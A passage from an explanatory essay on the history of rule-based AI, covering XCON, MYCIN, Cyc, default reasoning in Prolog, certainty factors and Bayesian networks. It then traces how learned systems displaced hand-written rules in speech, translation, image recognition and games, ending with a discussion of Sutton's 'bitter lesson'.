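The same change would cause a different fault in Prolog. A new clause doesn't suppress an old one, so the program would return both power supplies as possible answers for an export order until the programmer added a condition to the old rule.

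How often such things happen depends on how closely the rules are connected. In 1980 McDermott calculated that on average only three of XCON's rules could fire directly after any given rule. In the second half of that year he and his colleagues added two abilities that nobody had planned for. XCON could now configure an incomplete order without adding the missing parts, and it could follow a customer's special requirements. These additions took about 150 new rules and almost no changes to the old ones. McDermott saw this as support for the claim that rule-based programs can grow piece by piece.

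McDermott also found that XCON's rules became messy as the system grew. When OPS5 replaced OPS4, his group could have translated the 750 rules in a few weeks. Instead, they spent four person-months rewriting them and ended up with about 500 rules that could do slightly more. They eliminated about 150 rules just by removing redundancy, replacing groups of special rules with general ones, and simplifying the method. McDermott expected XCON to need rewriting more than once.

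*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules and still performed satisfactorily, but was getting harder and harder to change. That many rules form about 19 million pairs. Hardly any of these pairs interact, but a maintainer has to know which ones do, and often can't tell from the text of the rules. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, attribute the difficulty to developers of large rule-based systems, who usually don't specify what each rule is for.

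To solve this, DEC set about rewriting XCON in a new rule language, RIME. One aim was to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range, which had become too complex for one person. RIME was also a method for designing rules. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, observes that people understood XCON's task well enough to use the system every day, but not well enough to design a tool that would acquire the knowledge automatically. She hoped that RIME would lay some of the foundations for such a tool.

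The work on thyroid tests led to a more radical scheme called ripple-down rules, in which nobody edits an old rule. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert adds an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the exception applies only to cases that reach that rule. For example, a rule might report an underactive thyroid whenever a certain hormone is high. A pathologist who sees that report for a patient already taking thyroid tablets can add an exception for patients on tablets, saying that the dose may be too low. The exception can't change the report for patients who aren't on tablets. *Ripple down rules* reports that PEIRS, a large system for interpreting pathology results, worked this way, and that building it became a minor daily task for the expert. The drawback is that the expert may have to add the same exception to several rules.

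### Twelve changes a day

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 a day over 250 working days. If one person took half a day to find out what was needed, rewrite a rule and test the result, DEC would have needed about six people working on this full-time.

Most of this work went into improving and extending XCON rather than correcting mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues counted about 2,500 rules that DEC had added. Slightly under 40% of them made major improvements to XCON's knowledge, 10% made minor ones, 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables and arranging cabinets on the floor. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that DEC estimated 40 to 50% of the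 knowledge about its products changed every year, and they saw nearly the same rate for some of AT&T's telephone equipment. The rules therefore had to change about as fast as the products did, whatever language they were written in.

The AT&T group, however, thought a better language could make each change easier. They built a configurator, PROSE, that stored statements about the products, whereas XCON stored instructions. For example, interface cards and monitoring cards share seven slots on one kind of shelf, so PROSE has a statement that the number of interface cards is at most seven minus the number of monitoring cards. This is true whatever the program is doing, so PROSE could use it both to design an order and to check one that a customer had put together by hand, much as a Prolog program can use one rule for several queries. The software caught many contradictions between statements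 before anyone ran the program, and product experts could read the statements with a little help. PROSE cut the time needed to prepare an order from one to two weeks by hand to minutes. In 1993, AT&T was still writing product knowledge by hand and was pleased with the result.

Upkeep also needs trained people. Polit, who worked at DEC, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that upkeep is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later trained each new maintainer for about a year, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

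XCON was unusually large. *Expert systems in UK business* found that companies typically spent between three person-months and two person-years on a system before maintenance began. These smaller systems may never have grown large enough for their rules to become hard to manage. But some rule sets keep changing even when their subject does not. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites an expert system whose developers always found one more essential change, and argues that the field should focus less on acquiring knowledge and more on maintaining it.

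### MYCIN: good advice that nobody used

MYCIN's rules are the best evidence that people can write down expert knowledge well. MYCIN was written in Lisp, but like Prolog it chained backward from a question to the evidence. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten difficult meningitis cases in which nobody had yet identified the microbe. MYCIN, five specialists from the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed a treatment for every patient, and the researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

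The judges rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, and the student got 30%. MYCIN, three of the specialists and the patients' own doctors never failed to cover a treatable microbe. The study had only ten cases, and MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 while the best specialist received 50, so it supports the claim that MYCIN matched specialists on such cases, but not that it was better.

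Yet no hospital used MYCIN in routine care. The team had planned to try it on the wards but never did. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team laid the infectious-disease rules "to rest" in 1978, before the evaluation was published, because of what it had learned about introducing such a program into clinical practice. One complaint was that doctors couldn't volunteer information. They had to answer MYCIN's questions in a set order, even when they could see that its current line of reasoning would lead nowhere. Yu and colleagues list acceptance by doctors, cost and legal questions as issues their study did not settle.

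MYCIN therefore did not fail because its developers couldn't encode the necessary knowledge. But its rules also had to be kept current. Yu and colleagues think MYCIN succeeded partly because its advice on drugs was more recent than any textbook's. An advantage like that disappears within a few years once people stop updating the rules.

### Cyc and the hope of writing common sense once

XCON's rules about computers and MYCIN's rules about medicine were useless in other fields. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, thought that people could avoid starting from nothing each time if someone wrote down common sense once and all programs shared it. In 1984 he began the Cyc project at a research consortium that American companies had founded partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. His staff entered facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that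 dead people stay dead. They planned to enter enough for Cyc to read books and learn the rest by itself. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

Yuxi Liu's *Cyc: Obituary for the Greatest Monument to Logical AI* (2025) estimates that the project took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to accumulate about 30 million assertions over four decades. That averages 60 assertions per person per working day, at about $7 each. XCON grew from 700 rules to about 3,500 over more than 50 person-years, or by at most 56 rules per person per year. An average Cyc assertion must have been much simpler than an XCON rule, and presumably many were added in bulk. Cyc did find customers, including US government agencies and the Cleveland Clinic, but it never became able to read and learn unaided, which was how the project was supposed to escape the bottleneck.

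Lenat defended Cyc until his death in 2023. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that Cyc can do things language models can't be trusted to do, such as reason through many steps and show where each step came from. They suggest combining the two. On the effort of writing rules, Cyc's defenders point out that a general rule yields many conclusions, so a count of assertions understates how much the system can infer. They also say that rules can clash without causing a problem, because Cyc's developers divide it into contexts and it doesn't have to be consistent as a whole. It can include the assertion that vampires don't exist and also, in the context of a novel, that Dracula is a vampire.

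Cycorp, the company that took over the project, kept most of it private, so outsiders have had little chance to test these claims. *Project Halo* (Friedland and colleagues, 2004) is one exception. Three teams, one from Cycorp, had a few months to formalize about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their programs then answered new exam questions about well enough for a middling grade in the advanced chemistry exam that American school pupils take. The work cost around $10,000 per page, so a 500-page textbook would cost $5 million at the same rate.

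### Whether learning is cheaper

The argument that these costs put an end to hand-written rules has five premises.

1. A program that performs well in a real field needs a great deal of specific knowledge, much of it about exceptions.
2. Specialists can't simply dictate this knowledge, so people have to extract it and formalize it case by case.
3. Rules interact, so the more there are, the harder it is to add another.
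4. The facts change, so the work never ends.
5. A program that learns from data can do the job as well with less labour.

If all five premises are true, people should prefer learning to writing rules wherever they have data to learn from. After XCON, it is hard to dispute that systems need specific knowledge and that this knowledge is difficult to get from experts. Rules did become harder to add to XCON, but ripple-down rules and PROSE suggest that this depends a good deal on how people organise the rules. Changing facts are a problem for any method. A neural network trained on last year's orders, for example, would have no information about parts introduced this year. The first four premises establish only that rules take a lot of labour, so the conclusion depends on the fifth, that learning takes less.

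In *Did We Just Replace the 'Knowledge Bottleneck' With a 'Data Bottleneck'?*, Saba argues that researchers who turned to machine learning to escape the endless work of writing rules made no net gain, because they now spend their time collecting, cleaning and reshaping data. He cites unnamed studies in which data preparation takes almost 80% of data scientists' time. A 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data labelling, put the figure at 79%. A 2020 survey by Anaconda, which makes software for data scientists, found 45% for loading and cleaning data.

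Neither number settles the matter, because both are shares of working time and don't measure the total. Suppose a project takes eight days of data work and eight days of modelling. If better software cuts the modelling to two days, the share of data work rises from 50% to 80%, even though the project takes six fewer days. The comparison with rules is also lopsided, because expert systems needed data too. DEC had no single source that listed the properties of its 420 components, and compiling one took about three person-months, as long as writing XCON's first 250 rules.

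Those who think learning is still cheaper reply that data work needs less expertise and that its results carry over from one task to another. ImageNet, the image collection used in the 2012 image-recognition contest, is evidence for the first point. Its makers had almost 50,000 people in 167 countries sort pictures over the internet. That was an enormous amount of work, but anybody can say whether a photograph shows a dog, whereas a newcomer at DEC needed about three months just to become proficient in OPS5.

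Hand-written rules are also harder to reuse in a new field than the learned weights of a neural network. The MYCIN team removed the medical rules from its program and used the empty shell, EMYCIN, to build systems in other fields, but people still had to supply the rules for each one. Esteva and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, took a network that had already learned from 1.28 million everyday photographs and trained it further on about 129,000 pictures of skin. The work of labelling the everyday photographs therefore also helped it recognise skin cancer. Language models reduce the labelling further, because most of their training text needs no labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues, demonstrations and rankings from about 40 contractors were enough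 to make an existing model much better at following instructions.

The reply is weaker where the task requires expertise, because specialists' time is no cheaper than it was in 1980. The skin pictures needed diagnoses from dermatologists or laboratories, and AI companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade examples for their models. These specialists only have to make a decision, not explain how they reach it, which avoids the difficulty that Compton and Jansen described.

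Machine learning also needs examples, and sometimes there aren't any. On the day DEC launched a new disk drive, no customer had ordered one yet, so there were no past configurations to learn from. But someone who had read the drive's manual could write the rules that afternoon.

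## Uncertainty, exceptions and tasks whose rules nobody can state

The manual for a new disk drive gives the slots it fits and the power it draws, so turning the manual into rules only takes labour. Other knowledge is harder to write as rules, however many people work on it. Some rules have more exceptions than anyone can list. Some evidence makes a conclusion more likely without proving it. And people do some things well, such as recognising a face, without knowing how.

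### Birds that don't fly

The standard example of a rule with exceptions is that birds fly. Gupta, Salazar and colleagues, in *Prolog*, write it as a default rule, one that applies unless the program can prove an exception:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).
bird(tweety).
```

Here `not` is negation as failure, which most Prolog systems write as `\+`. For the query `flies(tweety)`, Prolog finds that Tweety is a bird, tries to prove that Tweety is abnormal, fails because it has no fact that Tweety is a penguin, and answers yes. Adding `penguin(tweety).` changes the answer to no. An exception for ostriches takes one more line, `abnormal(X) :- ostrich(X).`, and the rule about flying stays the same.

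The list of exceptions has no end, a difficulty AI researchers call the qualification problem. Gupta and colleagues mention wounded birds and baby birds, but caged birds, dead birds and birds soaked in oil are exceptions too. Downey's lecture slides, *Challenges for Logic AI Systems*, illustrate the problem with the rule that if you grab a piece of gold, you will be holding it. That is true unless the gold is slippery, nailed down or too heavy, or your hands are full.

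Any of these exceptions is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. But if nobody has thought of oil, the program answers yes for an oil-soaked gull as it does for a healthy one, and gives no sign that anything is unusual. This abrupt failure on cases that the programmer did not foresee is called brittleness.

Downey also uses the word for another fault. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If Tweety flies, then Tweety flies or the moon is made of cheese. If Tweety also does not fly, it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Plain Prolog programs can't contain a contradiction because they have no way to state that something is false. Answer set programs can, and a single contradiction leaves the whole program without a solution.

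### The logic programmers' reply

Gupta and colleagues think logic can accommodate exceptions. They argue that people constantly reason with defaults, jumping to conclusions and withdrawing them later, and that exceptions can have their own exceptions. For example, animals normally don't fly, birds are an exception, and penguins are an exception among birds. They accept that Prolog's poor handling of incomplete information limited its use in AI, but think answer set programming has solved this problem.

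The solution uses a second kind of negation, written with a minus sign. `-penguin(tweety)` means that Tweety is not a penguin, and somebody has to state this or give rules that prove it. `not penguin(tweety)` means only that the program can't prove that Tweety is one. If the program can prove neither `penguin(tweety)` nor `-penguin(tweety)`, the answer is "I don't know", which the French program of 1972 could already give but a bare Prolog query can't.

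The programmer can now choose how boldly the program guesses. Suppose the rule about penguins becomes

```
abnormal(X) :- not -penguin(X).
```

A bird is now abnormal unless the program can prove that it is not a penguin. If the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, the original version concludes that Tweety flies and this one concludes that Tweety doesn't. The cautious version makes sense when a wrong yes would be dangerous, as when deciding whether a patient can safely take a drug. But with twenty kinds of exception, somebody has to supply twenty negative facts about every bird, and the closed-world assumption was supposed to save people that work.

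Gupta and colleagues recommend s(CASP), a system that brings answer set programming into Prolog. Unlike most answer set solvers, s(CASP) doesn't replace variables with constants before solving, so its programs can use lists. It works backward from a query, as Prolog does, but gives more useful answers to negative questions. If the only fact is `p(a)`, a query for an X that is not p returns "no" in Prolog, while s(CASP) returns that X can be anything except `a`.

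One application is a program that recommends treatment for congestive heart failure. Gupta and colleagues say it performs on par with a cardiologist. Default rules suit this kind of medicine because doctors have spent decades writing down when not to give each drug. The rules make it easy to add an exception that overrides a general rule, but people still have to come up with the exceptions.

### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

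A neural network can learn exceptions from examples without anyone listing them. Most English verbs, for example, form the past tense by a rule, as "jump" does, but a learner has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". Researchers long thought that memorising examples got in the way of learning a general rule. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) work out mathematically when a model can do both.

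Each training example is a long list of random numbers with a label, plus or minus. A hidden rule determines most of the labels by multiplying each number by a hidden weight, adding up the results and taking the sign. A coin toss determines the rest, so the model can only get those right by memorising them. The training data doesn't mark which labels came from the rule. The model has to apply the rule to new examples and reproduce the coin-toss labels of the old ones.

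A linear model, which is a single neuron like the one that priced flats, can't both follow the rule and fit the coin tosses. If training found the hidden weights exactly, the model would apply the rule perfectly and get half the coin tosses wrong. Changing the weights to fit the coin tosses would make it worse at applying the rule.

Larger models can do both, and the mathematics shows why. Farné and colleagues study kernel regression, which labels an input by comparing it with every training example and giving similar examples more influence. If ρ measures how alike two inputs are, from 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones, the influence in their simplest version is

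influence = a × ρ + b × ρ²

Suppose each example consists of 10,000 numbers. For two random examples, ρ then typically has a magnitude of about 0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. When an input repeats a training example, ρ and ρ² are both 1. The b term therefore hardly affects new inputs but strongly affects training examples, so it works as a lookup table for the exceptions, while the a term represents the rule.

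The result depends on the balance between a and b. If one label in ten is set by a coin toss, the best balance is nearly equal. With about 2.2 examples for each number in the list, the model then memorises every exception and gets 20.8% of new examples wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The gap widens with more data, because a hundred times as much data cuts the best possible error about a hundredfold but the model's error only about tenfold.

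Farné and colleagues also trained ordinary image networks on 6,144 photographs. Cats had one label and dogs the other, and 1,228 photographs of cars had labels chosen at random. They then refitted the last step of a trained four-layer network in many ways. The version that was best at telling new cats from new dogs also reproduced the random label of every car. A two-layer network could not quite do both.

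A learned rule can therefore still hold when there are exceptions, even if nobody has marked them. But a memorised exception covers only the example it came from. Memorising a random label for one car doesn't help a network label the next car, and a network trained without pictures of oil-soaked gulls may well treat one as an ordinary bird, just as the Prolog program does. Penguins are easier because they look alike, so a network can learn a small rule for them.

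### Certainty factors

Many medical rules aren't true even by default. A symptom may make a disease more likely even though most people with the symptom don't have the disease. MYCIN dealt with this by giving each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that this number measures how much the evidence changes the expert's belief in the conclusion, not how strong that belief is.

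If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y − xy. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give

0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8

The order makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1. If the conclusion of one rule is the evidence for another, MYCIN multiplies their factors.

MYCIN's designers avoided ordinary probabilities because the practical method at the time, nicknamed "idiot Bayes", relied on two assumptions that were often wrong. It assumed that a patient had exactly one of the diseases under consideration and that, among patients with the same disease, each symptom occurred independently of the others.

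But *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) showed that certainty factors rest on similar assumptions. Probability theory measures evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A positive certainty factor equals 1 minus the reciprocal of this ratio, so 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5 and 0.5 to a ratio of 2. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, which here gives 5, or a certainty factor of 0.8. MYCIN's formula is Bayes' theorem in another form, and it is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

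Heckerman's example of evidence that isn't independent is the news after the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and a newspaper all report that thousands of people have died. Suppose each report has a factor of 0.6. Two of them combine to 0.84 and all three to about 0.94. But if all three reports come from the same telephone interview, they are one piece of evidence, and the total should stay at 0.6. If someone gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand, one report raises that chance to about 22%. Counting the same evidence three times raises it to 63%.

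### Bayesian networks

The underlying problem is that an uncertain rule, unlike a strict one, can't be applied without considering what else is known. The strict rule "if two lines are parallel, they don't meet" holds whatever else is true. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, give an example of an uncertain rule. One jar contains a black and a white jelly bean, another contains two white ones, and a third contains two black ones. You are given a jar at random, draw a bean, put it back and draw again. If the first bean is black, the chance that you have the mixed jar is still one in three. If you draw a white bean and then a black one, you certainly have the mixed jar. So no single number can express how certain the rule "if the bean is black, it is the mixed jar" is.

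Another of their examples, which Heckerman develops further, is about a burglar alarm. Mr Holmes gets a call from Dr Watson, a practical joker, who says that Holmes's alarm is ringing. Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable, says the same. Watson's call supports the alarm with a certainty factor of 0.5, and Mrs Gibbons's with 0.9. The alarm supports a burglary with a factor of 0.99, so together the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.94. Then Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can set off the alarm. With certainty factors, the earthquake makes the alarm more certain and so raises the factor for a burglary to 0.99, when it ought to fall because the earthquake explains the alarm.

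Holmes could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, but the rule would also wrongly apply when nobody had phoned. To get every case right, he would need a separate rule for each combination of observations, which means 1,024 rules for ten yes-or-no observations.

A Bayesian network, or belief network, is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each item has a table of probabilities that depends only on its direct causes. In Holmes's network, the alarm has two possible causes, so its table has four entries. The probability that it rings is 1% with neither cause, 20% with only an earthquake, 95% with only a burglary and 96% with both. No arrow goes from the burglary to Watson's call, because the burglary affects the call only through the alarm. The whole network has six yes-or-no items and needs 12 probabilities, while a complete table for them would need 63.

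With Heckerman's numbers, the probability of a burglary starts at 1 in 10,000 and rises to about 1 in 630 after the two calls. This increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16, or a certainty factor of 0.94, the same value the rules gave. The radio report raises the probability that the alarm really rang from 17% to 73%, but lowers the probability of a burglary to about 1 in 1,700. Certainty factors and the network agree until there is a second possible cause to consider.

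The network also lets experts give the numbers they find easiest. Doctors prefer to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which is fairly stable. A MYCIN rule instead requires an estimate of how often the symptom indicates the disease, which depends on how common the disease is at the time.

MYCIN's errors in arithmetic may not have mattered much in practice, since it did as well as specialists in its evaluation. *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (Doyle, 1983) notes that experts found it hard to commit to particular numbers, and that changing the numbers had little effect on such systems' performance. But a method can work on a narrow set of cases and fail on a wider one, and Heckerman found that the assumptions behind certainty factors rarely hold in practice. Edward Shortliffe, who had helped to invent certainty factors, later came to favor belief networks.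 *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, concludes that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

Cheeseman complained more bluntly, in *In Defense of Probability*, that AI researchers had forced problems of probability into a logical straitjacket. By the time Charniak (1991) wrote an introduction to Bayesian networks, they had become popular among AI researchers who worked on uncertainty. Strict rules were thus losing ground to probability before neural networks overtook symbolic research in citation counts in the mid-1990s.

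Bayesian networks were less of a break with expert systems than neural networks were. People still drew the arrows between variables and often supplied the probabilities, and people could read the resulting network. Probabilistic logic programs later added probability to logic programming too.

### Recognising without knowing how

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that we can recognise a familiar face among a great many others but usually can't say how. This is called tacit knowledge. Gupta and colleagues, who are committed to logic, agree that it would be very hard to explain why a sound is a siren. They would use machine learning to recognise the siren and logic to draw conclusions from it, such as that a tornado is near and it is time to take shelter.

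This problem differs from the one McDermott had with DEC's experts, who could at least say what was wrong when XCON made a mistake. If a program confuses two faces, anyone can see the mistake, but nobody can state the correction in terms of the program's input, which is the brightness of a few hundred thousand pixels. Speech recognition, translation and image recognition all depend on knowledge that people have but can't state as rules, and hand-built systems have been compared with learned ones in all three.

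### Speech

A recording of speech doesn't fully determine the words. The speech scientists Dennis Klatt and Kenneth Stevens tested how well experts could read spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies in a recording. About 25% of the experts' partial transcription of the sounds was wrong when they had only the pictures. When they could also use the vocabulary and grammar, they identified 96% of the words. So it was reasonable to think a speech recogniser needed a lot of knowledge about language.

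In 1971 the American defence research agency, now called DARPA, began a five-year programme to build such systems. They were to understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, and to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. These were the final results in 1976:

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Possible next words, on average | Sentences misunderstood |
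|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |

Hearsay-II had separate modules for sounds, words and phrases, which posted their guesses in a shared store called a blackboard. Harpy had a simpler design. Its builder combined a hand-written grammar with rules of pronunciation in one large network of 15,000 points, where every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence, and the program looked for the path that best matched the recording. Harpy was clearly the best of the four on these figures, but the comparison isn't fair to HWIM, which had to choose among six times as many possible next words.

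IBM's researchers attended the programme's meetings but didn't compete. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls how the group, which he led, approached the problem. For a recording A, it looked for the words W that make this product as large as possible:

P(A given W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone who says those words produces that sound. The group estimated it from recordings of people reading known sentences. The second term is the probability that anyone says those words at all. A linguist in the group promised to "just make a little grammar" for the second term, but never did. Instead, the researchers counted three-word sequences in IBM's internal correspondence.

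Suppose "the annual" occurs 100 times in the letters and "report" follows it 40 times. The estimated probability of "report" after "the annual" is then 0.4. If "picnic" never follows "the annual", its estimated probability is zero, and the recogniser will get it wrong however clearly the speaker says it. A purely statistical system can be as brittle as a set of rules. To avoid this, IBM mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words, so that "picnic" gets a small probability instead of zero.

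Learning from data also helped with pronunciation. People pronounce a sound differently depending on the sounds before and after it, and about 50 sounds make 125,000 possible three-sound combinations. Nobody could write a rule for each, so IBM had a program sort them into groups.

By 1984 IBM had met its goal of recognising a vocabulary of 5,000 words roughly as fast as people spoke. Speakers had to pause between words, and the system needed training for each speaker. It was never given the same test as the DARPA systems, so the results of that period don't show which approach was better. Jelinek thinks the best recogniser in the DARPA programme was Dragon, a statistical system from Carnegie Mellon, but it is not among the four systems in the final results.

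Clearer results came later from a statistical recogniser at Carnegie Mellon, which Lee, Hon and Reddy described in *An Overview of the SPHINX Speech Recognition System* (1990). It handled connected speech with a 997-word vocabulary from speakers it had not trained on. It got 94% of words right with a list of which words could follow which, and 71% without one. Knowledge about the language therefore still helped a lot, even though the recogniser had learned its models of the sounds from recordings.

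Two decades later, neural networks took over. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu reported that a deep network cut the share of wrong words in telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The network beat a statistical system in the tradition of IBM's, and hand-written rules had stopped being competitive long before.

### Translation

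Early commercial translation programs such as Systran used bilingual dictionaries and large numbers of hand-written rules about grammar and word choice. In 1988 IBM began to build a statistical system using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012) says this went against the prevailing view in both linguistics and AI. Noam Chomsky had written in 1969 that the probability of a sentence was an entirely useless notion.

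IBM used the same formula for translation as for speech, with the French sentence in place of the recording. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown and colleagues tested it on 73 short French sentences with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and judged 48% of the translations acceptable. That was encouraging for a program without grammar rules, but not good enough to compete with Systran.

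Three years later the American defence research agency did compare the two approaches, in a test with human judges and scores from 0 to 1. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger and colleagues, 1994) reports that IBM's statistical system scored 0.58 for fluency and Systran, which used hand-written rules, scored 0.54. Systran did better on adequacy, meaning how much of the original content came through, with 0.74 to IBM's 0.67.

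By 2005 statistical systems seemed far ahead. In an official American test on Arabic news, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 and Systran 0.11 on BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with human translations. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) found that BLEU greatly underrated Systran compared with human judges, so the real gap was probably smaller. Google had been using Systran for many languages on its website, but switched to its own statistical system by 2007.

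As in speech recognition, neural networks then replaced the statistical systems, which also learned from data. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu and colleagues had people rate translations on a scale from 0 to 6. For translations from English to Chinese, Google's older statistical system scored 4.04, the neural network 4.59 and human translators 4.99.

Some researchers who started with logic came to regret it. Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011) reports that Eugene Charniak, who wrote the introduction to Bayesian networks, said he and many others had followed a "false track" in believing that logic was the mathematics behind computational linguistics.

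### Images

The best-known contest of this kind is the ImageNet challenge of 2012. Entrants were given 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to train their programs. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph and was counted wrong if none was the right category. The winning entry, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, combined several neural networks and was wrong on 15.3% of the photographs. The runner-up was wrong on 26.2%. Some of the winning networks had trained on additional photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports an error of 16.4% without those networks.

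The runner-up combined hand-designed features with a classifier that learned from the same photographs. It wasn't a set of rules and had nothing to do with Prolog, although people sometimes describe this result as the day neural networks beat symbolic AI. A feature here is a procedure for turning part of a picture into numbers. The most widely used one, SIFT, divides a small patch into 16 squares. For each square, it measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers in total. Its designer chose these steps because the numbers stay much the same when the light changes or the object moves a little. The classifier learned from the labels what a dog looks like, so nobody had to write a description.

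Both systems therefore learned from examples. The runner-up learned only how to weigh measurements that people had designed, while the network also learned what to measure. The result is strong evidence against designing visual features by hand, but it provides little evidence about hand-written rules, which were no longer a serious competitor in image recognition. The designers of SIFT and similar features had still chosen useful things to measure. Many units in the first layer of the winning network learned to respond to edges in particular directions, which is roughly what SIFT measures.

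## The argument that data and computing power beat hand-written knowledge

In the ImageNet contest, the runner-up relied on SIFT and the winning network did without it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks this fits a pattern that runs through 70 years of AI research. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He set out the pattern in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), whose argument has four premises:

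1. Computation keeps getting cheaper at an exponential rate, so far more of it becomes available within a slightly longer time than a typical research project.
2. Two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as they get more computation.
3. Building human knowledge into a program helps in the short term.
4. In the long run, programs with built-in knowledge stop improving, and the knowledge gets in the way of better methods.

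Sutton concludes that researchers should build only methods of discovery into a program and let it make the discoveries itself. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy putting their own understanding into a program. The essay does not mention Prolog, but the hand-written facts and rules in a Prolog program are a clear case of built-in knowledge.

Hardly anyone disputes that built-in knowledge helps at first. The fourth premise is more contentious, and Sutton gives two reasons for it. Encoding knowledge takes time that researchers could spend on general methods, and the knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to speed up with more computation.

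### Chess and Go

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton credits the win to massive search. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means examining about 1.5 million positions, and looking six ahead means about 1.8 billion. Researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess complained that Deep Blue relied on brute force.

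But Deep Blue also relied on a lot of human knowledge. A search has to stop somewhere, and the program then has to judge which player is better off. In *Deep Blue* (2002), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe a scoring procedure with about 8,000 features of a position, most designed or adjusted by hand. The match supports the premise about search, but it doesn't show that human knowledge is a hindrance.

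Stockfish, a leading chess program, relied entirely on hand-written scoring rules until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. The hand-written rules hadn't held the program back, but by 2023 they contributed so little that they were no longer worth maintaining, and the developers deleted them.

Go provides a more direct test. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and beat the 2016 version 100 games to none, as Silver and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They also trained the same network on human games alone. That version was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day, as the third and fourth premises predict.

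But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of practice games against itself. DEC could not have used self-play to learn which cables a new disk drive needed.

Chess and Go also show that the bitter lesson is not an argument for neural networks over symbolic methods. A chess program's search is symbolic because it works on explicit positions and moves, under hand-written rules. Prolog also searches, through goals and clauses. Its search procedure is general, and the human knowledge is in the clauses. Sutton's argument therefore counts against filling a Prolog program with thousands of rules about a subject, but not against logical inference itself.

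### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton's main example from language is the DARPA speech programme of the 1970s, in which he says statistical methods beat methods based on human knowledge. But Harpy, the best of the four systems in the final results, searched a hand-written grammar, and statistical recognisers became clearly better only later. Over the following decades, speech recognition and translation did both move towards statistical methods, as he says.

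Many people have since cited the essay as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton disagrees with them. In a lecture at MIT, he treated language models as both an example of the lesson and a counterexample (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also depend on knowledge that people put into the training text.

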